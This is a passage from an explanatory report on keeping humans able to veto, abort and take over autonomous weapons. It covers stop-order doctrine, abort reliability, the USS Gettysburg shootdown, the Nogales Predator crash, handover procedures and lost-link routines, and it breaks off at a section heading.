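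A second reviewer helps most if they have different information from the first. If two people each miss 30% of errors independently, together they miss 9%. If both look at the same wrong label, they may miss close to 30%, and each may check less carefully because the other is there. More time does not solve this by itself. Technology and Society describes the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when planners meant to hit a warehouse about 500 yards away and a review failed to catch the error, which came partly from faulty maps. A second reviewer also adds seconds to the decision and requires more staff, and is of little use if the junior person does not dare to contradict the captain.

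Workload caps limit how many targets or weapons one person supervises, so they require either more operators or fewer simultaneous attacks. If the system attacks targets above the cap by default, the cap prevents operator overload but doesn't protect the people in those targets. Shorter shifts can reduce boredom and fatigue, but they mean more shift changes, and on the Gettysburg the warning about the IFF got lost during one. Close supervision is also risky in a massed missile attack. Hawley thinks operators who trust the automation too little can be overwhelmed because they deny it the freedom the situation requires.

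Most of these measures depend on training. Hawley's team wanted crews to practise repeatedly on difficult cases under expert instructors, instead of drilling procedures until they could pass a certification. A demonstration with soldiers from a Patriot unit went well, according to Armed Forces Journal, but the army mostly bought extra equipment and changed its training little. Keeping soldiers in the job long enough to master it would be a bigger change for the army. Hawley cites research suggesting that competence takes several years of full-time work, while the army's personnel system tends to move people on sooner.

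### Signs that a veto is not working

Commanders and inspectors can look for several signs before an accident happens:

- **Approvals that last a few seconds.** If a careful check takes 12 seconds and operators usually approve in three, they are not making one.
- **A veto that nobody uses.** How suspicious this is depends on how often the system is wrong. If 1% of its proposals are bad, the chance of 500 in a row being good is under 1%, so an operator who has approved all 500 has almost certainly missed something. If only one in 10,000 is bad, the same record tells an inspector almost nothing, and the only way to find out is to insert false targets in exercises.
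- **Operators who do not know the mode.** Anyone on shift should be able to answer at once what the system will do if they do nothing, and what will happen if they bring a launcher to ready.
- **Known faults that are missing from the screen.** An inspector can compare the maintenance log with what the current shift believes is working.
- **False tracks that crews have come to regard as normal.** They may be ignoring a fault that will later produce a convincing target.
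- **Improvised safeguards.** Patriot crews who put their launchers on standby had good reason to distrust automatic mode. A workaround like that usually means that the official controls do not give operators the pause they need, and the workaround may have dangers that nobody has tested.

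## Stopping an attack that has begun, and handling delayed or partial responses

An operator who spots an error after release must give the right order in time. Air-defence crews learn several stop orders, most of which let a missile already in flight continue to its target.

US air-defence doctrine traditionally separates three:

| Order | What the unit does | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
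| Cease engagement | Stops the firing sequence against one target, but may engage others | Carry on and try to hit the target |
| Cease fire | Stops firing at an object, but keeps tracking it | Carry on and try to hit the target |
| Hold fire | Stops firing at once, as an emergency measure | The unit must keep them from hitting the target, if that is technically possible |

The wording varies between manuals, so a local procedure should quote the current wording in full. In substance, only "hold fire" is an order to abort after release, while the other two orders veto further shots.

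The three orders are easy to confuse because "cease fire" sounds like the strongest, and "hold fire" sounds like an order given before shooting starts. An officer who sees a missile chasing a friendly jet and shouts "cease fire" has, strictly speaking, ordered the crew to let the missile continue.

*Multiservice Brevity Codes*, a list of code words that American forces use over the radio, defines the broader term ABORT as a "directive call to cease action/attack/event/mission". This definition does not specify what should happen to a missile already in the air. A human crew can often guess what the speaker wants, but software can't, so the designers of an autonomous weapon have to decide which targets each stop control covers, whether it blocks new launches, and whether it also recalls weapons already launched.

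### What an abort can achieve after release

For shells, unguided bombs and guided weapons with no receiver, the answer is nothing. The original Harpy is a launch-and-leave weapon of this kind.

Other weapons can be diverted. The SM-2, an American ship-launched anti-aircraft missile, takes steering commands from its ship in mid-flight, and some versions then home in on a radar beam that the ship bounces off the target. In principle, the ship can stop the attack by steering the missile elsewhere or switching off the beam. The missile will still be moving fast and carrying its warhead, and it will still come down somewhere.

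A third possibility is for the weapon to destroy itself. In June 2017 the destroyer USS John Paul Jones fired an SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor for ballistic missiles, at a test target. The sailor in charge of the data links mistakenly marked the target as friendly. This sent the interceptor a message to end the attack, and it blew itself up in flight, according to The War Zone's *Report Says Missile Defense Test Failed Because Sailor Pushed The Wrong Button*. The test counted as a failure, although the abort function worked as designed.

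The most useful kind of abort stops the attack but keeps the weapon available for another. Israel Aerospace Industries sells the Harop, whose operator can break off an attack and let the munition circle again before choosing another target. AeroVironment advertises a similar "wave-off" for its Switchblade. An operator who waves off a munition and then finds that the target was genuine can attack it a minute later with the same munition, which would be impossible if the munition had self-destructed.

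These categories describe a weapon at a particular moment, since a Harop a second from impact is no easier to stop than a shell. A brochure's claim of "abort capability" is therefore incomplete without the latest moment at which an abort works and what happens to the warhead afterwards. A weapon can also wait only as long as its fuel lasts, and then it must come down somewhere.

### Five states of a stop order

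A stop order passes through five states: **sent** by the control station, **received** by the weapon, **acknowledged** when the weapon's reply reaches the station, **carried out** by the weapon, and **confirmed** by the operator, ideally from a source other than the weapon's own message, such as radar or video.

The operator can observe only three of these. Receiving the order and carrying it out both happen at the weapon, perhaps 30 km away.

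| Last state reached | What may be wrong | What the operator should assume |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The order got lost on the way | The attack is continuing |
| Received | The reply got lost, or the weapon cannot transmit. On the screen this looks the same as "sent" | The attack is continuing |
| Acknowledged | The weapon has the order but cannot obey, or has passed the point of no return | The attack is continuing until something shows the weapon turning away |
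| Carried out | The weapon has stopped, but the evidence has not arrived | The attack is continuing. The price of this mistake is a false alarm |
| Confirmed | The weapon may take up another target | This engagement is over, and nothing more than that |

The table is right for anyone trying to protect the people at the target, but wrong for anyone relying on the weapon for defence. While a crew doesn't know the state of an order, it should base each decision on the worst case for that decision. Suppose a crew orders an interceptor to abort because its target might be a friendly jet, and gets no reply. The crew should warn the jet as if the interceptor were still chasing it, and also ready its close-in gun as if the abort had worked and the target were a missile.

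More messages do not remove the uncertainty entirely. Suppose the operator sends "stop" and the munition replies "stopping". The operator then knows that the order arrived, but the munition has no confirmation that its reply did. The operator can acknowledge the reply, but won't know whether the acknowledgment got through.

Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, and it has no solution. Suppose some exchange of messages could make both ends certain, and take the shortest one that works. Its last message must be necessary, since otherwise a shorter exchange would work. But that message might get lost, and its sender cannot tell whether it arrived. The sender therefore cannot be certain, so no such exchange exists.

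This matters less for stopping an attack, because the munition can act on the order without confirming what the operator knows. A single reply is enough to tell the operator that the order arrived. But if designers make the munition wait for agreement, for example by requesting confirmation before it turns away, a lost answer lets the attack go ahead even though the order arrived. A double check like that belongs on the operator's console, before the order goes out.

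Because orders get lost and repeated, sending "stop" twice must have the same effect as sending it once, so the control must not be a switch that resumes the attack when pressed again. Orders must also be numbered in sequence, or a "continue" sent before the stop could reach the munition after it and restart the attack.

### The missiles that the Gettysburg fired

In December 2024, the captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg decided to fire after the crew mistook a returning F/A-18 for a cruise missile. Although a human made that decision, the events of the following minutes would matter just as much with an autonomous weapon. The Navy released its investigation a year later, but the public version is the most heavily redacted of the four reports on that deployment, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s* (2025), so the record has gaps.

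The cruiser launched its first SM-2 at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time. The jet's two crew members watched it climb and thought it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. In that same minute, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had labelled an enemy missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," according to Air Force Times' report on the investigation.

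The Gettysburg still fired at a second F/A-18, 92 seconds after the first shot, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025). Air Force Times puts both launches between 11:25 and 11:26. If those times are exact to the minute, the lawyer saw the friendly symbols at least half a minute before the second launch, which is enough time for a veto if someone is ready to give one.

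No one responsible for giving the order to stop gave it. The investigation found that the battle watch captain, an officer responsible for following the fight, did not order anyone to "break engage, hold fire, or cease fire" for almost five minutes. It also found that the strike group's admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to intervene.

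Calls to cease fire went "ignored or unheard", according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. This is consistent with the finding about the battle watch captain if the calls came from other people. Ignored and unheard calls are different failures, although the caller hears no response in either case. Preventing unheard calls requires a better circuit or a quieter room. An ignored call suggests that the listener did not believe the caller or did not think the caller had the right to give the order.

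WHRO reports that the cruiser was about to fire at a third jet when somebody on board yelled "abort", and the crew held its fire. This was the simplest kind of stop, because the veto was given in a shared room, didn't depend on a radio link, and came before there was a missile to recall.

The reports are less clear about the second missile. The pilot of the targeted jet lit the afterburners and nearly ejected, but waited after seeing the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the jet and hit the sea. The Washington Times reports that it "deactivated before impact", but does not explain how or by whom. In the week of the shootdown, Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether the Gettysburg had switched off the missile's guidance. The Aviationist's *Let’s Examine the Pilots’ Accounts Emerged After the Friendly Fire Incident* (2024) describes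 an account, attributed to one of the pilots, in which the carrier's captain ordered all ships to abort any missiles they had launched. The Navy had not confirmed that account.

These reports are consistent with an abort from the ship, but also with the missile running out of energy while chasing an accelerating jet. We can't tell which happened from the burnt-out motor, because missiles of this kind normally coast for the last part of a long flight. Even if the carrier's captain did order an abort, that wouldn't show that the missile responded to it. The near miss is therefore poor evidence that a crew can abort an SM-2 in time.

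The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis software, including one that also affected friend-or-foe identification on other ships, and has started 15 training initiatives. Better identification should mean fewer mistaken shots, but it would not by itself get a stop order from a pilot's radio to the person at the firing console any faster.

### Twelve munitions and one order

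The Gettysburg's crew had one or two missiles in the air at a time. A group of munitions is harder to stop, even if each of them is fairly reliable. Suppose an operator sends an abort order to 12 munitions, and each has a 95% chance of obeying. (The figures are illustrations.) If the failures are independent, the chance that all 12 stop is:

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

One abort order stops all 12 munitions only 54% of the time. There is a 34% chance that exactly one continues its attack and a 12% chance that two or more do. For a 99% chance of stopping all 12, each munition would need a more than 99.9% chance of aborting when ordered.

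If the order is repeated and the second attempt is independent of the first, the chance that a munition responds to neither is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The chance that all 12 stop then rises to 0.9975¹², or 97%.

Real attempts are often not independent, because whatever blocked the first order is still there a few seconds later. The second order will also fail if the munition has a broken receiver, is behind a hill, or has a software fault that makes it reject the message. Suppose 3% of the munitions cannot receive any order, and random losses make up the rest of the 5%. The second attempt then raises the chance of stopping all 12 from 54% to 69%, and a hundred more attempts would leave it at 69%.

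A failure can also affect the whole group at once. If all 12 munitions get their orders through one relay aircraft that fails 5% of the time, each munition still obeys with 95% probability, and an average of 0.6 still carry on. But the operator now stops the entire group 95% of the time, compared with 54% over independent links, and stops none of it the other 5%. The relay is better if even a single hit would be a catastrophe, as on a crowded shelter, but independent links are better if the main fear is a mass attack on the wrong convoy.

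A commander can learn very little from a manufacturer's figure of 95% without a list of what causes the other 5%. A second path is most useful when it shares as little as possible with the first, which means using a different radio, antenna and relay, and preferably a different operator's console.

In the earlier example of a diving munition, the order took 1.5 seconds to arrive, a reply would take as long to return, and the munition needed three seconds to divert. An operator who waits for the missing reply before trying again loses the three seconds of the round trip, in which the munition dives another 180 metres. It is better for the console to send the order over every available path at once and repeat it until the operator has confirmation, since a repeated "stop" does no harm.

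### Late and incomplete obedience

A response is partial when a stop order takes effect late, or on only some weapons or functions. The group calculation covers the case where only some weapons respond.

A late response to a stop order is easy to overlook because the log records the order as carried out. An order that takes effect four seconds after the point of no return does not prevent the strike. A record of stop orders should therefore give the time of each state and compare it with the deadline, rather than just count successful orders. A late response can also create a new danger. If the operator has assumed that a silent munition is lost and it starts to return a minute later, it may fly through airspace just reopened to helicopters.

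A munition can also carry out only part of an abort. It may break off its dive but keep sending the target's position to nearby munitions, one of which then attacks. An operator watching only the first munition would wrongly conclude that the abort had succeeded, so confirmation has to cover every munition in a group that shares targets.

### When stopping does harm

Aborting an attack is not always safe, because an interceptor that destroys itself becomes falling debris and a diverted munition carries its warhead somewhere else. The missile that missed the second F/A-18 exploded in the sea and hurt nobody, but over a city it would have landed among bystanders.

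Planners can reduce this risk by choosing in advance where to send aborted weapons, such as a stretch of water, a field, or the emptiest part of the search area. They also need to check that the weapon can get there. The illustrative munition travels 180 metres in the three seconds it takes to divert, so a field two kilometres away is no use in the last part of the dive. If nobody has chosen a place, the operator has to weigh a harm that is visible on the screen against one that isn't. Aborting will still usually be right when a munition is diving at a bus full of people, because it is unlikely to hit another such group at random. The decision is harder when the doubt about the target is slight and the surroundings are crowded.

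In missile defence, the greatest danger is often failing to stop an incoming attack. In 2017, a sailor pressed a button by mistake and caused a Missile Defense Agency test to fail. The agency's director had ruled out the interceptor and the Aegis system as causes within about a month, according to the CSIS Missile Defense Project's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test*. In a real attack, the same mistake would have left a ballistic missile on its way to its target.

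The sailor used the button to label the target, and the label then triggered the interceptor's self-destruction. Designers of such consoles should list every action that can end an engagement, including changes to a target's identity, and show the operator the consequence beforehand with a warning such as "Marking this track friendly will destroy the interceptor." An extra confirmation step would prevent some accidents, but it would also delay every justified abort. When the operator has only seconds to act, it may be better to let the stop control work with one press and require confirmation for labelling.

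The harm from a wrong abort also depends on when it happens. In the earlier time budget for the fast missile, the last useful launch came 15 seconds after detection. A crew that aborts an interceptor at 12 seconds and immediately realises its mistake can fire another. At 18 seconds it is too late to do so, and only the inner defences are left. This gives crews a reason to settle doubts early, but not to let an interceptor hit what they now believe is a friendly aircraft.

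It also matters how many interceptors an abort order covers. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), a field manual on air defence, describes a "complex integrated attack", in which aircraft and missiles arrive almost simultaneously from different directions and heights. If a battery has six interceptors in the air against such an attack and one is heading for a doubtful target, an emergency order that recalls all six exposes everything the battery defends.

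Aborting every engagement on a defensive system can leave a base undefended. Aborting only the doubtful engagement avoids this, but selecting one track out of six takes longer than pressing a single button to abort them all, and a hurried operator may select the wrong one. A reasonable compromise is to make the single-target abort the quickest control on a defensive system, and the group abort the quickest on munitions that hunt for vehicles. An unnecessary group abort of those munitions wastes some of them and perhaps misses a target, which is seldom as bad as leaving a base undefended.

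### Handling a partial response

Suppose an operator has sent 12 munitions to attack radar vehicles when a patrol reports refugees entering the area. The operator orders all 12 to abort. Ten seconds later, radar shows nine leaving. One has acknowledged the order but is still flying towards a target, and two have not replied.

1. **Establish what is still active.** Three munitions are, because nobody has confirmed that they have stopped. The crew should identify them by number, with their last known positions, and block any further launches. On the Gettysburg, blocking the second launch would have done more good than anything anyone could do about the missile afterwards.
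2. **Repeat the order by another path.** The console has been repeating it automatically, but the two silent munitions may need a route that it has not tried, such as a relay on another aircraft. The munition that acknowledged has a working radio, so a new route is unlikely to help. A different order might: if it cannot return to waiting, perhaps it can still divert or destroy itself.
3. **Warn those at risk.** The patrol can take cover and may be able to move the refugees, and friendly aircraft can keep clear. The warning should cover everywhere the munitions could reach. With 20 minutes of fuel at 30 metres per second, that is up to 36 km. The mission's boundary may well hold them in, but a munition that has ignored one instruction is a bad one to trust with another.
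4. **Report.** The commander needs to know how many munitions are active, where they were last seen, when their fuel runs out, and what the crew has already tried. "Abort sent" is a dangerous report, because a busy listener will hear "aborted".

The steps are numbered by priority, but the crew shouldn't wait to finish one before starting the next. If two people are on duty, one can keep trying to reach the munitions while the other radios the patrol. A crew of one should let the console repeat the order and use the time to warn the patrol, since the patrol's radio may be the only link that still works.

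The crew also needs a rule for when the emergency ends. A silent munition stays on the list until somebody sees it on the ground or enough time has passed for its fuel to run out, with a margin for a tailwind or a wrong fuel estimate. Until then, nobody should reopen the airspace, tell the refugees that it is safe to move, or send more munitions into the same area, which would make the silent one much harder to pick out.

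## Handing control from machine to human or from one operator to another

A hand-off is the transfer of control from machine to human, or from one operator or control station to another. Armed forces need hand-offs because shifts end, drones fly out of a station's radio range, consoles break down, and situations arise that the software can't handle. During a hand-off, it can become unclear who is able to stop the weapon. A crew that sends a stop order from a different console needs to know that the weapon will accept orders from there, because often it won't until someone transfers control.

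### Six steps, and who holds the veto

The sender should keep the veto until the weapon itself has shown that it takes orders from the receiver.

| Step | What happens | Who holds the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The sender names the weapon and the receiving station, and states whether engagement authority moves too | Sender |
| Readiness check | The receiver checks the link, the screen and the position of every control | Sender |
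| Transfer of state | The sender passes on the weapon's position, fuel, faults, targets, current orders and default action | Sender |
| Acceptance | The receiver repeats the main points and says "I accept control" | Sender |
| Confirmation | The weapon reports its new controller to both stations, and the receiver tests this with a harmless command, such as moving the camera | Receiver, though the sender can still order a stop |
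| Release | The sender gives up access | Receiver |

The weapon has to confirm a handover because two operators can agree that control has moved while the weapon still accepts commands only from the first station. It is safer to store the only record of who has control on the weapon and show that record on both operators' screens.

Between confirmation and release, the weapon should accept a stop order from either station, but only one station at a time should be able to steer it or order an attack.

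A weapon that searches for targets should begin no new engagements between the handover request and the release of control. If a munition is already diving, the sender should finish or abort that engagement before handing over control. Holding fire is riskier for a ship's defences, so crews should transfer control of those between raids, or one launcher at a time while the others stay active. If the receiver doesn't accept by a set deadline, control stays with the sender. If the link fails during the transfer, the weapon follows its lost-link routine.

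When a machine hands control to a human, the software must not treat silence as acceptance. An operator who has been supervising the weapon already holds the veto and now has to steer as well. If nobody has been supervising it, nobody holds a veto until the hand-off is complete, so the weapon should hold fire from the moment it requests the hand-off.

### The Nogales crash

At about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, traced the crash to a hand-off between two consoles in the same room (*Safety Recommendation*, 2007).

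The pilot flew the drone from one console, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from another that looked almost identical. Each had a "condition lever" whose function depended on which console was flying the drone. On the pilot's console, the forward position kept fuel flowing to the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and normally sat in the middle.

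When the pilot's console froze, he moved to the camera console and switched control to it. The checklist called for matching the levers on the two consoles first, but he did not consult it. The camera console's lever was still in the middle, so switching control closed the fuel valve and the engine stopped.

He noticed that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The main display on the camera console did not show engine data, because camera operators don't use it. Another screen showed it among several other warnings, in no order of priority, and every fault sounded the same tone. He could not tell whether the second console had frozen too. He sent the drone onto its pre-set route for lost communications, but without an engine it sank below the line of sight of the ground antenna. According to the NTSB, the second console was working, and he should have been able to restart the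 engine if he had diagnosed the problem quickly.

The readiness check failed first, because nobody compared the levers. Confirmation then failed too, and the pilot lost his chance to recover. A test command with a visible result would have shown him that the console worked, and a clear engine warning would have told him what to fix. All this went wrong even though the pilot was only changing seats, not handing over to another person.

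The NTSB named the skipped checklist as a probable cause, along with the absence of a flight instructor, who had to be present for the pilot to be allowed to fly. The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, which has no condition lever, but 27 on the Predator B. When the console froze, he telephoned an instructor in another building, although a technician who could have helped with the checklist was in the room.

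There had been warnings before the accident. The consoles had locked up nine times in three months, including twice that day before take-off. Staff swapped the main circuit boards between the two consoles to clear the last of these faults, which may have just moved the problem to the backup. In July 2004, a US Coast Guard crew had accidentally cut the fuel to a very similar drone while switching positions, but managed to restart it. The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007), a synopsis of the accident report, recommends that all drone operators report safety-related malfunctions to the Federal Aviation Administration within 30 days. Such a rule might have alerted the border agency to the Coast Guard's near miss.

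A proposal made after the crash would block any transfer while the two consoles' levers were set differently. This is better than relying on a checklist, but a frozen console may report its lever positions wrongly or not at all, and the block could then keep control from leaving the broken console. Comparing the receiving console's levers with the drone's current settings would be safer. Designers could also have the drone keep those settings until the receiving operator deliberately changes one. On an armed drone, the equivalent danger would be a switch that changes the camera mode on one console and arms a missile on the other.

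### How quickly people take over

The best measurements of handovers come from cars that drive themselves part of the time and alert the driver when they reach their limits. Puscas also draws lessons for weapon interfaces from vehicles, because researchers have studied automation for much longer than autonomy.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. On average, drivers took 2.72 seconds to act after an alert or a critical event on the road. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers little reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues also summarise an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which covered 25 studies and found an average of 2.96 seconds, with times from 1.14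 to 15 seconds.

Some studies compared two conditions directly, which shows what slows people down:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Visual alert only, compared with sound or vibration | 1.41 seconds slower |
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |

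The figures for visual alerts and closed eyes each come from five or fewer studies, but they support some simple precautions for an operator on call, such as an audible alarm, free hands and recent practice.

Planners should not use the 2.72-second average in a time budget. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and their averages left out drivers who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on unusually slow responses, and that their analysis cannot establish how much time is safe. They also found that response times varied more in conditions with slower averages, so a hand-off that is slow on average probably has some very slow cases.

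### Why a fast reaction is not enough

These studies timed drivers until they braked, steered or pressed a button. In some, turning the wheel by two degrees was enough, and a driver can do that before working out what is on the road.

Drivers with more time used some of it to check their mirrors and adjust their position before taking over. In several experiments, drivers with little time reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A short takeover time can therefore indicate a poor takeover. Liang (2025) credits the meta-analysis with finding that longer time budgets improve performance, but the meta-analysis measured only how quickly drivers took over. The evidence on quality comes from other work that the meta-analysis cites, including a review of 11 studies.

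A weapon operator usually has more to work out than a driver, who can see the road directly and knows how a car behaves. The operator may be looking at delayed video of an unfamiliar place, and has to learn what the weapon is attacking and under what orders. An operator who took control in 2.7 seconds and then spent the 12 seconds allowed for reviewing a track in the earlier example would need almost 15 seconds, but the time budget for the fast missile left only ten.

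Stopping a weapon can be simpler than driving a car because the operator doesn't have to steer, but they still have to judge whether stopping is right. Losing track of the situation hurt performance in Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation. They did not measure how long operators took to regain control of a weapon, so a force would have to do that with its own crews and equipment.

In a planned hand-off, the receiver can show some understanding of the situation before accepting control, such as by naming the current target, the default action and the time left to abort. If they can't, the sender should keep control. In an emergency there may be no sender to help, so the console has to present this information as soon as the operator sits down.

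### Transfers between control stations

One station may control a drone at takeoff and another, hundreds of kilometres away, may control it during its mission. STANAG 4586, a NATO standard, is meant to let allied stations control one another's drones. An unsigned draft of its third edition defines a handover as passing control of a drone, its payload or both from one control system to another, or transferring control of the data link.

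The payload can be a camera or a weapon, and the draft separates control of it from control of the aircraft. It lists five levels of access:

1. receiving sensor data indirectly;
2. receiving it directly from the drone;
3. controlling and monitoring the payload;
4. controlling and monitoring the drone in flight;
5. controlling and monitoring launch and recovery.

These levels are independent, so one station can fly the drone while another controls its weapons. An operator who says "I have control" may mean only control of the camera. Operators need to name each function, including the power to abort, when they request and accept control.

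The draft also allows a station to monitor a drone without controlling it. Before a hand-off, the receiver can watch the drone for several minutes and come to understand the mission while the sender still holds the veto.

A station needs an authorised connection before it can send flight commands, including the one that terminates a flight. This keeps unauthorised stations from interfering, but a backup station without access cannot stop the drone in an emergency, so planners should arrange its access before launch. The draft allows a delay of up to half a second for the termination command and one second for commands to weapons and other stores. Neither figure includes the operator's thinking time.

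Some drones have only one directional antenna for their data link, and it may be unable to point at the station handing over control and the station receiving it at the same time. The draft includes messages for coordinating a handover under this constraint and for reporting the status of a handover. There may still be a period when neither station can reach the drone, and the drone should not begin an engagement during that period.

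Two armies could comply with the draft and still follow different procedures, such as using different words for accepting control, because it leaves operators' proficiency and the concept of operations to others. The draft has a general command for weapons and other stores but lists weapons delivery among the functions without common message formats, so an allied station may need the manufacturer's own controls to stop an attack. SAI Global's *STANAG 4586* (2017), a standards catalogue entry, lists a newer edition, which anyone buying or testing a station should check.

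### Two controllers, or none

Suppose one station passes a loitering munition to another nearer the front. The second operator says "I've got it", meaning that the munition has appeared on the screen. The first operator thinks the second has accepted control and turns to another task. The munition then selects a bus as its target. The second operator sees the mistake but has permission only to monitor, and the first is no longer looking. If the munition attacks unless an operator stops it, the bus is hit even though both stations were staffed and both links worked.

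The opposite error is for two people to believe that they have control. One may abort an attack while the other, thinking the munition has malfunctioned, orders it to continue. Or both may see the bus and each assume that the other will abort, so that neither does.

If the sender releases control before the receiver confirms taking it, there may be a gap when no one controls the weapon. Waiting for confirmation prevents the gap but makes the two periods of control overlap. For a weapon that hunts vehicles, the overlap is much safer, provided that both stations can stop the weapon and only one can direct it. After either station orders a stop, the weapon should not resume until the operator in control has seen who stopped it and why, and has given a new order.

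Fixed phrases also help. The local procedure should define "I see it" and "I accept control" differently, and should assign no meaning to "I've got it". Each screen should name the station in control, because a green light marked "connected" doesn't identify it.

### Building in a way back to human control

Law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and law student Carolyn Sharp argue in *Reentering the Loop*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, that states should build "reentry" command pathways into autonomous weapons. They assume that states will have already confirmed that these weapons can comply with the law, and they reserve human reentry for the rare situation that the data did not prepare the machine for.

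The timing is the most convincing part of the proposal, because a commander who discovers a problem during a mission cannot add a receiver to a munition in flight or train a crew in time. Jensen and Sharp also argue that commanders cannot be responsible for an errant weapon if they have no means of controlling it or turning it off. That is too sweeping, because a commander can be at fault for launching such a weapon, but the argument does give commanders a good reason to demand those means.

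A Russian officer once declined to report an apparent nuclear missile attack, although his computer rated the data as highly reliable, and the attack turned out not to be real. This shows the value of human doubt, but it is weak evidence for late takeovers. The officer was already on duty and following events, and did not have to take control of anything. He used information from outside the computer to withhold a report, which is much closer to a veto than to a hand-off.

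A person who takes over late may do worse than the machine. The Predator's engine ran normally until the pilot took control at the second console. Jensen and Sharp accept that human intervention could lead to worse results, including unlawful ones.

Whether a late handover to a human helps depends on what the weapon is for. Suppose a weapon proposes 1,000 attacks, 20 of them on protected targets. A person brought in late stops ten of those 20, but also wrongly stops 49 (5%) of the 980 valid attacks. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile if the weapon is used against trucks. If it intercepts missiles, 49 missiles get through, and the late handover may well have made things worse.

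Jensen and Sharp would hold people responsible for unjustified interventions but excuse those that were reasonable in the circumstances. They also want states to encourage operators to override the machine when necessary, because people tend to defer to it. These aims conflict if operators risk punishment for a mistaken override but not for letting a mistaken attack continue, because doing nothing is then safer for their careers. A force that adopts the proposal should judge the decision to override and the decision not to by the same standard.

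The objection to late takeovers also applies much more strongly to steering a weapon than to stopping it. To guide a diving munition to a new target, an operator has to understand its speed, surroundings and orders. To abort the dive, they may need only a good reason to think the target is wrong and a safe place for the munition to go. Designers can therefore provide separate controls for steering and aborting. If trials show that crews need 20 seconds to take over properly and only eight remain, the console should stop offering manual control but keep the abort button working for as long as an abort can still succeed.

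## Withdrawing a weapon when contact is lost or permission ends

If nobody can contact an autonomous weapon, it can only stop by itself. A withdrawal routine is the set of steps, fixed before launch, that a weapon follows to stop threatening targets and then return, wait or disable itself.

*RQ-7B Adverse Procedures* describes a simple routine for a lost link, when the American Shadow reconnaissance drone loses communication with its operator. The drone waits 15 seconds in case the link comes back, then flies to a holding point and circles. After an hour without contact, it cuts its engine and comes down by parachute. The parachute system works only between 500 and 2,000 feet, so the earlier steps have to keep the drone in that range.

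This routine only has to bring the drone down safely. An armed drone also has to stop attacking, and should do so first. A munition has not withdrawn if it can still select targets while circling at its holding point.

### What should trigger a withdrawal

| Trigger | What the weapon needs to detect it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link | A receiver and a time limit for silence | A short limit ends missions over brief dropouts; a long one leaves the weapon unsupervised |
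| Expired time | A clock | Planners allow too long |
| Boundary crossed | Its own position | With a wrong position, the weapon can leave the area undetected |
| Target no longer matching | A sensor, and software that can recognise the change | The software misses the change |
| Recall order | A working link | The order never arrives |

The clock is the most dependable of these because it depends on nothing outside the weapon. Jamming can defeat several of the others at once. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that electronic warfare often degrades or falsifies satellite navigation signals, so a drone may lose track of its position as well as contact with its operator. The Ukrainian drones in that article compare the ground below with stored satellite images, which should also help them stay inside a boundary. Every routine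 should still include a time limit.

The triggers also differ in how much they should stop. A target that no longer matches is a reason to end only that engagement, and the weapon can keep searching if its permission is still valid. An expired permission ends the search as well as any engagement under way.

### Continue, wait, return, land or disable

| Response | When it is the safer choice | Main danger |
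|---|---|---|
| Continue to a target that a person chose | The strike is seconds away and the target is military by nature, with no civilians nearby | Nobody can call off the attack |
| Wait without attacking | Contact will probably return, and the weapon can circle over an empty area | It runs out of fuel |
| Return | It has enough fuel, a clear route and a base that expects it | Its own side mistakes it for an attacker |
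| Land or ditch | It cannot get home but can reach an empty place | Someone finds a live warhead |
| Disable itself | It cannot land safely, or the enemy might capture and reuse it | Falling debris, or a warhead that fails to disarm |

Many weapons continue their mission when they lose contact, so planners have to compare continuing with the other options, even though it is not really a withdrawal.

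What a drone does after losing its link may matter less to nearby aircraft than whether people expect it. In *UAS Contingency Management*, Fern, Rorie and Shively had 12 retired air traffic controllers manage a simulated busy sector near Los Angeles with one drone in it. After losing its link, the drone turned back after one minute, turned back after eight minutes, or kept to its planned route. They found no significant difference in safety or in the controllers' workload. But twelve people are too few to rule out a modest difference, and the conditions were favourable because the controllers knew beforehand that drones might turn back or carry on, and the drone's pilot contacted them when the link failed. Air-defence crews in a war may get no such call, and the USS Gettysburg fired at two jets that were returning home.

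The right response to a lost link also depends on the phase of flight. In September 2020 an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, was rolling along a runway in Kuwait when another crew tried to launch a second Reaper on the same radio frequency. The first drone lost its link and began an uncontrolled turn. Its lost-link procedure then acted on the engine, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* (2021), and the drone left the runway and suffered catastrophic damage. Designers need to check what each step of a lost-link procedure does on the ground as well as in the air. A lost link is also poor evidence of an enemy attack, since the interference in this case came from the drone's own side.

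### The Fire Scout and the Reaper

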